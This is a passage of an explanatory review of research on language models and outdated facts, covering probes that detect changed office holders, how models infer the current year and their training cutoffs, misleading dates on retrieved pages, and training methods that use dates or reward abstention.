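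Answers that matched nobody on the list were much more common than outdated ones. Mousavi and colleagues found the opposite for very famous posts, where most wrong answers had once been true. The posts here are more obscure and the models are small. Some unmatched answers may be right or outdated, because Wikidata's list can have gaps and the software can miss an alternative spelling.

### A probe for changed facts

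Elbadry and colleagues then trained a probe for each model to predict whether a fact had changed since the cutoff. The probe's input is the activations at the first meaningful token of the model's answer. They trained it on 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest, so no test fact appeared in the training data under a different year.

A probe can use the year in the question as a clue, because a question about 2025 is far more likely to involve a change after the cutoff than one about 2012. With all years included, the probe's AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.98. Limiting the test to years after each model's cutoff lowered the range to between 0.80 and 0.93, with Mistral highest and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 lowest. Removing time expressions from the prompts, on the questions where this was possible, lowered the average AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.88, so the probe doesn't depend mainly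 on such words.

The probe also worked on kinds of fact that were not in its training data. In the larger set of 18 relations, training on 17 and testing on the remaining one gave an average AUROC of 0.82.

Methods based on confidence scored 0.49 to 0.56, no better than guessing. Some measured how widely the model spread its probability over possible answers, or whether its repeated answers agreed. Others were probes that read correctness or uncertainty from the activations. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that such methods measure the wrong signal, because a model can give an outdated name with high confidence. On average, 31% of the stale-recall answers had higher confidence than the model's median correct answer about an unchanged post.

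Part of the failure probably comes from these models' high overall error rate. Llama 2 gave 279 right answers and 1,741 wrong ones about posts that had not changed hands. If most answers are wrong whether or not the post changed hands, low confidence can be a reasonable sign of a wrong answer but a poor sign of a change.

The probe's scores were only weakly correlated with those of separate probes for correctness and uncertainty, with no correlation larger than 0.20 in either direction. Elbadry and colleagues also found that the probes' directions in activation space were nearly perpendicular. This is weaker evidence, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too.

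Another probe separated stale-recall answers from unmatched ones, roughly the distinction between outdated and fabricated answers, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. For some models there were few outdated answers to train it on, only 18 for Qwen, and it may partly detect how familiar the model is with the post. The result still suggests that a model's activations often differ between recalling a real past holder and producing an unsupported name.

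### How could a model register a change it never saw?

A model can't know about a change that is missing from its training text. A probe can still learn to pick out answers that are likely to be out of date, because its labels come from Wikidata in April 2026 and give it information the model never had. Similarly, someone who studied a thousand medical files from 2022, together with a list of the patients who had since died, could learn to pick out likely deaths in other files from 2022, even though those files would record only ages and diagnoses and none of the later deaths.

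Training text can contain similar signs that someone will soon leave a post. When Llama 2's training text ended in September 2022, Tom Wolf was in his last months as governor of Pennsylvania. The state constitution barred him from a third consecutive term, and the election was two months away. The text ended too early to include Josh Shapiro replacing him, but it contained plenty of evidence that Wolf would soon be replaced.

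The most obvious sign is how often a post has changed holders before. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.905 on posts with at least one previous change, compared with 0.709 for the formula described earlier, which uses only past changes and elapsed time. Some of the probe's lead came from distinguishing between kinds of post. When Elbadry and colleagues scored each kind separately and averaged the results, the formula's AUROC rose to 0.743 and the probe's fell to 0.882.

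The rest of the lead could come from signs the formula ignores, such as a holder's time in office, an approaching election or an announced retirement. The *MuLan* probes had already shown that activations carry information about which kinds of fact can change. All the facts in this test can change, so the probe has to pick up something more specific.

The probe does worse when the training text offers fewer signs of likely change, as it should if it relies on those signs. On posts with no earlier change, its AUROC was 0.777. Elbadry and colleagues also searched Dolma, a large public collection of training text, and counted how often each post's holders appeared near a year or a word such as "since" or "former". The AUROC was 0.782 for the quarter of posts with the fewest such mentions and 0.945 for the quarter with the most. None of the six models was trained on exactly this collection, so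 the counts are only a rough guide to their training text.

The probe's average score was negative in all six models when they named a former holder of a post that had not changed since the cutoff, but positive for former holders of posts that had changed. The probe therefore doesn't simply respond to an old name in the answer. The results also fit the idea that it detects signs of change in the post itself.

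Some of the changes treated as unseen may also have been in the models' training data. Cutoff dates are approximate, and companies may tune a model on text written after the main training data. Elbadry and colleagues repeated the training without facts whose label would differ if the cutoff were up to a year earlier or later. In the set of 18 relations, the AUROC fell only from 0.882 to 0.840. But they kept the test facts the same, so this result can't rule out that a model had been trained on text about some of the changes in the test.

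Comparing scheduled changes with sudden ones would be a better test. A probe that detects signs of likely change should do well when a governor reaches a term limit and poorly when a healthy governor dies in an accident. If it did equally well on both, a more likely explanation would be that the model was trained on text from after its stated cutoff.

### The comparison between models

Elbadry and colleagues offer further evidence that the probe reads each model's own knowledge. They took posts whose holder changed between the cutoffs of two models and gave both models the same questions. The probe for the model with the earlier cutoff gave the higher score with a probability of 0.975 to 0.998, depending on the pair of models. They argue that the wording of the question and the fame of the post can't explain this difference, because both were identical for the two models.

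The largest comparisons had 985 and 984 questions, which is too many for unseen facts alone. Holding out a fifth of the 1,994 questions about years after Llama 2's cutoff would give about 400, and holding out a fifth of the full set would give about 700. So the comparison must include facts that the probes had trained on, unless Elbadry and colleagues rotated which facts they held out. They describe such a rotation for other analyses but not for this one.

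This matters because every fact in the comparison is labelled as changed for one model and, in most cases, unchanged for the other. A probe that memorised the labels of its training facts would get nearly perfect results without detecting anything about the information stored in the model. The figures of 0.80 to 0.93 on held-out facts are a better guide.

Even on unseen facts, the comparison wouldn't show that a model's internal state reflects changes missing from its training data. In the Pennsylvania example, a model with a September 2022 cutoff has learned about a governor who is about to leave, and a model with a December 2023 cutoff has learned about a governor who took office in January 2023. A probe that detects signs of likely change should give the earlier model the higher score.

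### Why one probe worked and the other didn't

The probe for changed facts scored 0.80 to 0.93, while the probe for conflicts scored only 0.47 to 0.66. The two probes had to predict different things, and the choice of models doesn't explain the gap, since both studies used versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Elbadry and colleagues compared posts that had changed hands since the cutoff with posts that had not. Signs that a post is likely to change hands help to tell these two groups apart, for example that football clubs often replace their coaches or that a governor's term was about to end. In the data from Hossain and colleagues, every record is a change, so the same signs don't help to tell records that produced a conflict from those that didn't.

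A conflict depends on how strongly a model has learned two names, and on whether adding a date would change which one it gives. The probe received only the activations from the plain question, so it had to predict the effect of a date without seeing the dated question. If many conflicts are near-ties that a small rewording can reverse, some of the labels are close to random and no probe could predict them well. The training data also contained few conflicts, between 123 and 399 for each model.

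A high score from the probe for changed facts means that someone new has probably taken over a post since the cutoff. The model may not have learned the new person's name, and if it hasn't, a better prompt can't bring the name out. A system could use the score to decide which answers to look up, as Elbadry and colleagues tried in a simulation.

### Only small models so far

None of the models in either study has more than 9 billion parameters, so they are far smaller and weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Larger models learn more about obscure posts, which should leave fewer gaps but more chances for two names to compete. The share of conflicts was higher in the larger of the two Qwen models, at 7.1% compared with 4.1%, but this is the study's only comparison between models that differ mainly in size.

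Probes don't necessarily get better as models grow. The probe for changed facts had an AUROC of 0.83 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 0.80 on the 9-billion one. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports a similar pattern for separating questions that a model can answer from those it can't. The AUROC was 0.953 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.923 for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and 0.890 for a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model. Three models from two families are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to assume that the same probe would work as well on a much larger model.

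## How does a model know how old its information is?

To judge whether "Tveit works at Kvartsfjell" is still true, a model needs today's date and the date of the evidence for it. Most questions include neither, and training gives the model only rough clues to both.

### Guessing today's date

Without a date in its prompt, a model can only infer the current year from its training text. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) uses two tasks to measure which year models infer. The first gives a model the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and compares the probability of "was" or "were" with that of "is", "are" or "will". The model's *tense year* is the first year for which the past tense is less likely. The second task asks for the current year directly, using ten different prompts, and the average answer is the model's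 *stated year*.

In 13 base models, the tense year differed from the training cutoff by about 10 months on average. The stated year was much less reliable. Two sizes of OLMo 2, an open model with a December 2023 cutoff, gave answers that averaged 2011 and 2016, and the smaller model's answers had a standard deviation of 15 years.

After fine-tuning on example conversations, both model sizes answered 2023 to every prompt. In instruction-tuned models generally, the tense year and the stated year both fell within a year of the fine-tuning data's cutoff. The two years are therefore consistent with each other, but they can still be out of date when someone uses the model. A model that assumes it is 2023 will treat a job title from 2023 as new, even when someone asks about it in 2026.

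Van Adrichem and colleagues then tried to move both years. They fine-tuned the smaller OLMo 2 on conversations in which they had shifted every number from 1000 to 9999 by a fixed amount, and made eight models with different target years:

| Target year | Stated year | Tense year |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 | 2020 |
| 2005 | 2005 | 2020 |
| 2008 | 2008 | 2020 |
| 2017 | 2017 | 2020 |
| 2029 | 2030 | 2029 |
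| 2041 | 2041 | 2040 |
| 2058 | 2058 | 2050 |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2022 |

The stated year was always within a year of the target, but the tense year matched the target in only one model. This is probably because the model learns the two at different stages. A consistent stated year first appears during fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on different years can replace it. The tense year comes from pretraining, where phrases like "In 1995 there was" occur throughout an enormous amount of text. When van Adrichem and colleagues counted such phrases in OLMo 2's pretraining data, the counts implied nearly the same year as the model's tense year.

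The choice of tense and the stated year also seem to work differently inside the model. In the larger OLMo 2, a single direction in the activations at the year's last token controls the choice of tense, much as if the model were recalling a fact about that year. The researchers found no consistent mechanism for the stated year.

The direction of the shift probably also matters. Moving every date back 35 years turns "In 2010 there was an election" into "In 1975 there was an election", which fits what the model already learned. Hardly anything in the shifted text implies that 2010 is still to come. Moving dates forward 18 years gives "In 2028 there was an election", which contradicts pretraining and should push the tense year later. This would explain why the tense year followed three of the four forward shifts and none of the backward ones.

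Even for the forward shifts to 2041 and 2058, the models' tense probabilities across all years fit the target worse than a constant 50% for each tense would have.

### Stated and measured cutoffs

The simplest stand-in for the date of a model's information is its training cutoff, which many developers publish. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) checked these dates with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, such as when the actor Adan Canto died. Nobody could have answered the questions reliably before the events happened. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looked for dates at which the tested model's average score dropped.

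| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 3 | November 2024 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
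| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

A model can be years off when asked for its own cutoff. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, possibly because so much online text quotes early versions of ChatGPT giving that date.

Most of the 35 models' scores dropped more than once. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. It declined to answer 29%, 47% and 95% of the questions in these periods. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that these partial cutoffs may come from separate stages of training. If so, a single cutoff date doesn't show that there is a long period about which the model has only limited information.

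But 18 of the 35 models, from ten developers, had a drop in January or February 2023. That so many developers ended a training stage in the same two months seems unlikely. At least some of the drops seem more likely to have a shared cause, such as harder questions about later events or less news in the web data that many developers use.

Even a correct cutoff is a poor guide to the age of most of the training text. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and measured which versions each model predicted best. The training data for RedPajama, an open model, included a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the model predicted the versions from mid-2019 best. Over 80% of the Wikipedia articles in its training data were versions from before 2023. New web crawls still pick up old copies of articles, and the software that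 removes duplicates often misses them.

### When the last evidence is much older than the cutoff

When few pages mention a person, measuring the age of the information from the model's cutoff can make it seem much fresher than it is. Suppose a staff page from June 2017 says that Ellen Marsh manages a laboratory at a hospital in Ohio, and it is the only page about her in a model's training data. The model's cutoff is June 2026. Anthropic's reference page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives that date for both the training data and the reliable knowledge of the model it describes. In December 2026, someone asks where Marsh works.

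Six months have passed since the cutoff, but nine and a half years have passed since the page. The Weibull curve fitted earlier to American jobs gives very different chances that she still works at the hospital:

- Counting from the cutoff, S(0.5) is about 87%.
- Counting from the staff page, S(9.5) is about 26%.

A model that counted the information's age from its training cutoff would give a confident answer that is probably wrong. The 26% is an average for American workers, and laboratory managers may well stay in their jobs longer, but no plausible adjustment would make nine and a half years equivalent to six months.

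The cutoff is a much better guide to how current the information is when the person is a president. If a president had left office before the cutoff, the training text would have contained many reports of it, so the absence of such reports is strong evidence that the president was still in office at the cutoff. But Marsh might have left the hospital in 2020 without any public record of it.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Let S be the chance that a person stayed in the job from the date of the page until the cutoff, and let r be the chance that the model would have learned of a departure if there had been one. If the model has learned of no departure, then

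P(still there at the cutoff) = S / (S + (1 − S)(1 − r)).

For Marsh, S(9) is about 28%. If r is zero, the absence of news provides no evidence and the answer stays at 28%. The answer rises to 44% if r is 50%, and to 89% if r is 95%. These values of r are made up, but r must be close to 1 for a head of state and close to 0 for most people. The cutoff is therefore a reasonable starting point only for people whose job changes make the news.

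Even if the training data includes an announcement of Marsh's new job, that one mention could have little effect on the model's answer. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that models recall the names of prominent subjects much better than those of obscure ones, but that prominence helps much less with dates. The paper takes this as a sign that each fact needs enough mentions of its own.

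The model would also need to identify its evidence as dating from 2017. Some researchers have trained models on timestamped text to help with this.

### Dates attached to retrieved pages

A search can return the staff page with a date, but that date may not show how old the text is. It could be the date when someone wrote the page, the date when someone later changed it, or the date when a search tool collected it. A tool that collects Marsh's page on 4 December 2026 still gets text from 2017.

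A page's collection date can help show whether its information is current. If a hospital removes people from its directory when they leave, then finding Marsh in it today is good evidence that she still works at the hospital. An archived copy of the page gives no such evidence, however recently someone downloaded it.

*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the collection dates of archived copies mislead models. The models receive two versions of a Wikipedia page, each labelled with its revision time and a collection date. In one case, the August 2024 version lists the ice hockey player Jordan Harris at the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the July 2025 version lists him at the Boston Bruins. The models must name his team on 16 July 2025, so the newer version has the right answer.

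The researchers then changed only the collection dates. In one condition, the newer version had 16 July, the date in the question, and the older version had 17 July. In the other, they swapped the two dates. The text and the revision times stayed the same, so the swap should have made no difference.

Across 595 pages, giving the older version the question's date lowered the share of correct answers by 38 to 51 percentage points in five open-weight models. Qwen 2.5 72B fell from 77% to 28%. The models mostly switched to the older answer, so they evidently relied more on the matching date than on the revision times that showed which version was newer.

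Telling models not to choose by collection date barely helped, with losses of 38 to 51 points on a separate set of 128 pages. The effect was larger for invented companies and organisations, at 92 to 96 points, so it doesn't depend on a model remembering the older answer from training.

Reasoning reduced Qwen3.5's loss from 30 to 11 points, but Nemotron 3 Nano still lost 52 points with reasoning on. The two strongest models in the study, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, lost at most about two points on the Wikipedia pages, too little to distinguish from chance. Smaller models, which developers often use to save money, seem to be the ones at risk.

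The effect is also larger when the collection dates are close to the date in the question. When both were months later, swapping them changed the scores by no more than about six points. Oh and colleagues assigned most of the dates themselves, so their results don't show how often real search tools cause such errors.

### What a date in the system prompt can fix

The easiest way to give a model today's date is to put it in the *system prompt*, the instructions a developer places before the user's messages. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, Claude's website and mobile apps use system prompts to supply the date at the start of every conversation, but those prompts don't apply when developers use the model through its programming interface.

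This works well for the year a model states, but much less well for its tense year. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned a small OLMo 2 model with a year in the system prompt, then tested it on 351 target years. It stated the target year 94.6% of the time, but its tense year matched only 1.7% of the time. Qwen3.5 27B stated the right year every time, and its tense year matched 53% of the time, the highest tense-year match of any model they tested.

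With today's date, a model can work out someone's age or whether a fixed term has ended. If it also has the date of the evidence, it can calculate how old that evidence is. In the Ellen Marsh example, the system prompt gives the model today's date, December 2026, but not the date of the evidence, June 2017.

Giving a model today's date also doesn't ensure that it uses newer information it has already learned. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, studied Vietnam's reform of July 2025, which reduced 63 provinces to 34. They tested models that had learned about the reform, using questions about places whose old province no longer existed. With today's date in the system prompt and reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers.

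Putting the date in the question worked better, much as it led models to name newer office holders in the experiments described earlier. When reasoning was on and the question included a phrase such as "as of" followed by the date, seven of eight models never answered with only the old province. One explanation is that the model has to infer which period the answer should cover when the date is in the system prompt, but not when it is in the question.

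However, including the date in the question also made Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 wrongly assign some places to a neighbouring province, even though the reform had left their province unchanged. A similar error about people would be to name a new employer for someone who never left their job. The size of the effect could be quite different for jobs, partly because the questions named districts that no longer exist, which may have prompted the old answer.

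Adding a date might also affect answers that have nothing to do with time. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) found that some providers insert the date without showing it to the user. Changing only the date shifted scores by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and 14 on maths problems. But these are the gaps between the best and worst dates in a whole year, and no date was consistently better. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) found no statistically significant loss at plausible dates after correcting for the number of comparisons, so the risk to unrelated answers seems a weak reason to leave the date out.

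If a change happened after the cutoff, the model needs the new fact as well as the date. Simon Willison, a software developer who follows Anthropic's system prompts, reported in April 2026 that the prompt for Claude 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump was president and give the date of his inauguration. Without this information, the model would deny that he was president, partly because it had learned that he falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election.

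A fact in a system prompt can go out of date too. In August, Willison quoted a notice from Claude Opus 5's system prompt about export controls that had affected Anthropic's models after the training cutoff. The notice warned that the situation might have changed since it was written, and told the model to search for newer information if it could.

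## Can training teach a model when facts hold and when they lapse?

Training might teach a model the dates of the facts it learns, because many documents come with a date that developers usually leave out. Putting today's date in a prompt doesn't do this. Researchers have used dates in pretraining, when a model learns most of its facts, and in fine-tuning, when it learns how to answer questions. These methods help models match facts to years, but have taught them little about how quickly each kind of fact expires.

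### A year in front of the text

Dhingra and colleagues took T5 and continued its training on news articles from 2010 to 2018. They hid a name or date in each sentence for the model to fill in, and put the article's year in front. A question in the same format looks like this:

> year: 2014 Theresa May holds the position of ___

A model trained on sentences paired with their year answered that Theresa May was Home Secretary, which is right for 2014. A second model, trained on the same sentences without the year, answered that she was prime minister, a post she took up in 2016. This second model often chose whichever answer had been more prominent in the news.

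The question comes from TempLAMA, the test set with the Cristiano Ronaldo example quoted earlier. Dhingra and colleagues built its 50,310 fill-in-the-blank questions from Wikidata and gave each one a year. The questions cover nine relations, including a person's team, post, employer and political party. No subject appears in both the training and test questions, so a model must have learned the tested facts from the news or from T5's original training. The scores below, out of 100, measure word overlap with the right answer.

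| Training on news from 2010–18 | Questions about 2010–18 | Questions about 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| No year | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| A separate model for each year | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Year in front of the text | 29.6 | 22.2 |

These gains are small and depend on model size. Adding the year didn't help the smallest T5, but it raised the score of the largest, which has 11 billion parameters, by about two points. None of the models predicted the facts that changed after 2018. The model trained with dates did better on 2019 and 2020 only because it more often repeated answers that were still right.

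An article's date is also only a rough guide to when its facts were true. A 2018 profile may mention a job that someone left in 1995, and the prefix is still 2018. But only about 4% of the news sentences themselves mentioned a year between 2010 and 2018, so for most sentences a rough date was better than none.

### Confidence about years to come

Dhingra and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned that some answers are more likely to change than others. They took questions that a model had answered correctly for 2018, changed the year to each year from 2019 to 2029, and measured the probability the model assigned to the 2018 answer. The probability fell in every model. In the model with dates, it fell faster for questions that had more than one answer between 2010 and 2020 than for those with only one, which is roughly what should happen if the model has learned something about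 how often answers change.

A second test used 86 questions about the future, all with a city or country as the answer. Some of the answers change often (where the NBA All-Star Game takes place), some rarely (the city an athlete plays in) and some never (where the Space Needle is). The model trained with dates became steadily less certain about the first group. Its uncertainty about the other two groups stayed nearly flat until 2022, then started to rise, even for the answers that never change.

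The model may have seemed cautious about the future partly because it had never seen a prefix later than "year: 2018". An unfamiliar prefix could make a model less certain about everything, including facts that don't expire. This can't be the whole explanation, because the three groups behaved differently. The model without dates also put the groups in the right order when the question named a year, so training evenly on news from many years may already teach a model some of the difference between them.

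### Adding new years, and what later work found

When articles from 2019 became available, Dhingra and colleagues trained the existing models further on an equal mix of new and old text. The model with dates needed 10,000 steps to match one retrained from scratch for 300,000 steps, and it forgot little about earlier years. The model without dates also learned about 2019, but got worse on 2010 to 2018. With a year in front of the text, a player's new club doesn't contradict his old one, so the model can retain both facts.

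Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, tested this more cleanly with biographies of 25,000 invented people, covering 2000 to 2024. Their birthdays and birth cities never changed, their universities and fields of study changed a few times, and their employers changed more often. Small models that were trained on the dated records in random order could answer questions about any year. Models that were trained on the same records in chronological order could answer questions about the most recent years but quickly lost the ability to answer questions about earlier ones, even though every record included its year.

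The explanation is that a model learns to use the year only if the year helps it predict something. Zhao and Zhu measure this benefit as

lowest loss without the year − lowest loss with the year = MI(value; year | person and attribute),

where MI, the mutual information, is how much the year reveals about the value once the person and attribute are known. In chronological order, one person's neighbouring records nearly always name the same employer, so over any short stretch of training the benefit is close to zero. In random order, a record from 2005 may appear near one from 2020 with a different employer, and only the year can explain the difference. For a birthplace the benefit is zero in any order. Random order therefore gives a model a reason to treat employers and birthplaces differently.

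Dates also made models trained on randomly ordered records easier to correct. Overwriting one fact took 17% to 26% fewer training steps than in models without dates, depending on model size. Models trained in chronological order needed even fewer steps. Zhao and Zhu got most of both benefits by shuffling the older records and keeping the recent ones in order.

Models trained on real web text may not need date prefixes to avoid forgetting. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on web pages collected after their cutoffs. Five of the six improved on questions about later news, and five improved on questions about earlier news. Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in such a collection are new, so the training data repeated plenty of old material, much like the half-and-half mixture.

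Those averages combine many changes in opposite directions. On true-or-false questions about the period before its cutoff, the larger OLMo 2 model switched 26% of its answers from wrong to right and 9% from right to wrong. Some of these switches must be guesses that happened to change. But a developer who refreshes a model this way can't assume that it will still answer correctly about a particular fact, such as someone's employer.

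Prefixes are practical in larger training runs too. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), models trained on documents that began with detailed labels needed 60 billion tokens to reach the performance that normally took 100 billion. The study focused on training speed, though, and doesn't show whether a date prefix would help models keep track of changing facts.

### A separate model for each period

Another approach is to train one model per period. Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, trained six small models, which they call experts, on web text from 2013–14, 2015–16 and so on up to 2023–24. When a question comes with a year, the system switches off every expert from a later period and combines the rest:

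P(next word) = w₁P₁(next word) + w₂P₂(next word) + …

The weights w add up to 1. They can be equal, or a small additional network can set them according to the question.

The model answers a question about 2016 without using text collected in 2019. Faro and colleagues tested this on 10,063 multiple-choice questions whose wrong options included answers from earlier and later years. The best versions of the model scored about 3% higher than ordinary models with 3 billion parameters, although each expert had only 480 million. They also chose answers from the wrong period up to 15% less often.

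The combined experts had less general ability than a single model of the same design trained on all the text at once. They averaged 49.6% on eight standard tests, compared with 52.5% for the single model. Faro and colleagues put the loss at 5.6% of the single model's score, or about three percentage points. Some loss was likely because each expert saw between 9 and 25 billion tokens instead of the full 100 billion. Faro and colleagues also sorted pages by the date of collection, so a 2023 expert learned from plenty of older pages.

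For questions about the present, there are no later experts to switch off, so all six contribute and the older ones can outweigh the newest. Suppose someone changed jobs in 2023, the five older experts each give the old employer a probability of 0.6, and the newest gives the new employer 0.6. With equal weights, the old employer gets 0.5 and the new one 0.1. Learned weights could correct this, but only if they favour recent experts more for jobs than for birthplaces.

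Dhingra and colleagues point out that a model trained on one year of text can't learn how often something changes, such as that the football World Cup takes place every four years. Comparing experts trained on different periods might still reveal this. If all six give the same birthplace but four different employers between them, the employer is the less stable fact. Faro and colleagues compared their experts in this way to study how associations with the word "coronavirus" shifted, but not to estimate how long facts last.

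Financial researchers want models with strict cutoffs so that they can test forecasts of past events using models that weren't trained on the outcomes. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes chat models trained only on text up to a given date, and checks them by asking who won each American presidential election. A strict cutoff keeps out later facts but doesn't ensure that the model has learned earlier ones. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) found that small models of this kind scored near chance on events both before and after their cutoffs.

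### Fine-tuning towards a chosen year

Models already trained on mixed, undated text often give an answer that was right a few years before their cutoff. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) tried to move these answers to a later year without teaching the model new facts. They collected 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables. Each question had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2 has a September 2022 cutoff, but its answers best matched those for 2019.

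They compared three methods:

- **Prompting.** The prompt contains five example questions with answers for the chosen year, and each question ends with "as of year 2022, the answer is".
- **Fine-tuning to one year.** The model trains on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers. The text never mentions the year. To avoid teaching new facts, the researchers chose questions for which at least some of the model's own sampled answers came close to the 2022 answer.
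- **Adaptive fine-tuning.** For each question, the researchers look for the latest year whose answer the model can produce. They then train it to state that year before answering.

| Llama 2 70B | Match with 2022 answers | Match with any year's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompting | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuning to 2022 | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 25.7 | 57.9 |

Fine-tuning raised the 2022 score by 62%, but prompting did nearly as well. With fine-tuning, though, users don't have to add anything to their questions. Training on answers from random years didn't move the model towards the present, so the improvement didn't come only from practice at answering in the right format. Fine-tuning could also move the model backwards, and fine-tuning to 2010 gave 2.8 times the original score on 2010 answers.

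Even after fine-tuning, the model matched the answer for at least one year about twice as well as it matched the answer for 2022. The comparison is a bit unfair, since matching any of 24 years' answers is easier than matching one particular year's. But many of the model's answers were evidently still outdated.

A model aligned to 2022 hasn't learned what may have changed since then. The fine-tuning teaches it to pick the latest name it has for a post, but doesn't include later dates on which that name might be wrong or reward the model for being less sure. In December 2026 the model would give the 2022 holder as confidently as in December 2022. It also can't learn from this data to tell lasting facts from short-lived ones, because the data contains no lasting facts. The average question had almost 16 different answers in about 21 years.

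The adaptive version comes closer because it gives a dated answer, which a system could use to calculate the elapsed time. However, the model learns to state a year that its answer matches, rather than the date of its evidence. Suppose its only source on a museum director is a page from 2014, and she was still in the post in 2022. The model's answer matches the 2022 table, so the method labels its knowledge as from 2022. This makes old evidence look most recent for the people who stay in their posts longest. The published scores also cover only the answers, not the stated years.

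Changing a model's assumed year can be superficial in other ways. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that fine-tuning on shifted dates mostly changed only the year that models state. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* reports that when GPT-5 had to answer as of a past date, it claimed to know the outcome of 1% of events instead of 39%, but its accuracy hardly changed.

### Training models to abstain

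A model could be trained to abstain when it can't determine whether a fact still holds. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this on TimeQA, a set of questions about particular periods, each paired with a long passage. Some of the questions have no answer. For example, GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre when asked who Anna Karina's spouse was from 1966 to 1967, although she had divorced in 1965.

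Training had two stages. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters first learned from worked solutions by a stronger OpenAI model. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which it tried out answers and received a reward for each:

- 1 point for answering "No Answer" when there was none
- up to 2 points for a right answer, one for an exact match and up to one for overlapping words
- 0 for inventing an answer to an unanswerable question, or for abstaining when there was an answer

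Using the required format earned another half point. After training, this small model answered 43% of the easier questions and 36% of the harder ones exactly right, compared with 40% and 30% for GPT-4o.

The model's abstention improved less consistently. On the easier questions, reinforcement learning led the model to abstain when it should more often than training on examples alone did. On the harder ones, it abstained less and invented more answers. Abstention also depended heavily on the share of unanswerable questions in the training data. In the original easier set, that share was 12.4%, and the model largely ignored the option to abstain. When Zhou and colleagues raised it to 50%, the model abstained every time.

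The reward makes both results likely. Suppose that a model can't tell which questions are unanswerable and earns an average of 0.9 points for each answerable question it answers. If 12.4% of questions are unanswerable, always answering earns 0.876 × 0.9, or 0.79 points per question, and always abstaining earns 0.12. If 50% are unanswerable, always answering earns 0.45 and always abstaining earns 0.50. A small change in the share of unanswerable questions can therefore switch the best strategy between always answering and always abstaining.

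The reward also favours guessing when the model has a good idea of its chances. If it is 60% sure that a question has no answer, but would get the answer exactly right if there is one, abstaining earns 0.6 on average and answering earns 0.8.

What the model learned didn't carry over to other tasks. On SQuAD, a reading test with 1,531 unanswerable questions, the untrained model correctly abstained on 1,266 of them but also abstained on 1,047 questions that had an answer. After reinforcement learning on the easier TimeQA questions, the model almost stopped abstaining on SQuAD, doing so on only 11 unanswerable questions and 4 answerable ones.

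Other reward designs depend on the model's chance p of answering correctly. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) gives refusing a reward of 1 − p, so answering has the higher expected reward only if p is above one half. It also penalizes the model for refusing too often overall. *KARL* (2026) estimates during training which questions the model can answer correctly, and teaches answering and abstaining in two stages so that the model doesn't end up refusing everything. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives abstention a fixed reward, and the model abstains more often when that reward is higher.

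None of these rewards would handle a fact that expires after training. TimeQA tests whether a passage contains the answer, and the other rewards depend on what the model can answer during training. If a model correctly names a chief executive on the day its training ends, these rewards encourage that answer and do nothing to make the model less likely to give it three years later.

### The closest attempt so far

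No one appears to have published work in 2026 that trained a language model on how quickly facts go out of date. Researchers have trained a separate model to predict how long an answer will stay correct, but this doesn't change the model that answers the question.

Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) made the closest attempt in *Engram Injection*. They stored dated facts about invented people in a small addition to the weights of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and gave it the current time as a set of numbers. If someone's favourite city changed from Boston to Seattle, the model should answer "Boston" for a time before the change and "Seattle" for a time after it, without seeing either record again.

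The model stored the facts, recalling 92 of 100 in an early test, but it failed to choose the right one for a given time. The main test had 62 pairs of questions, with one question before and one after each change. Each question was asked seven days after the relevant fact was recorded, and training had excluded all gaps of five to nine days. Two versions of the method got both answers right for none of the pairs. When the same Qwen model was instead given the dated records in its prompt, it got 59 pairs right, and all 62 when a search first picked out the four most relevant records.

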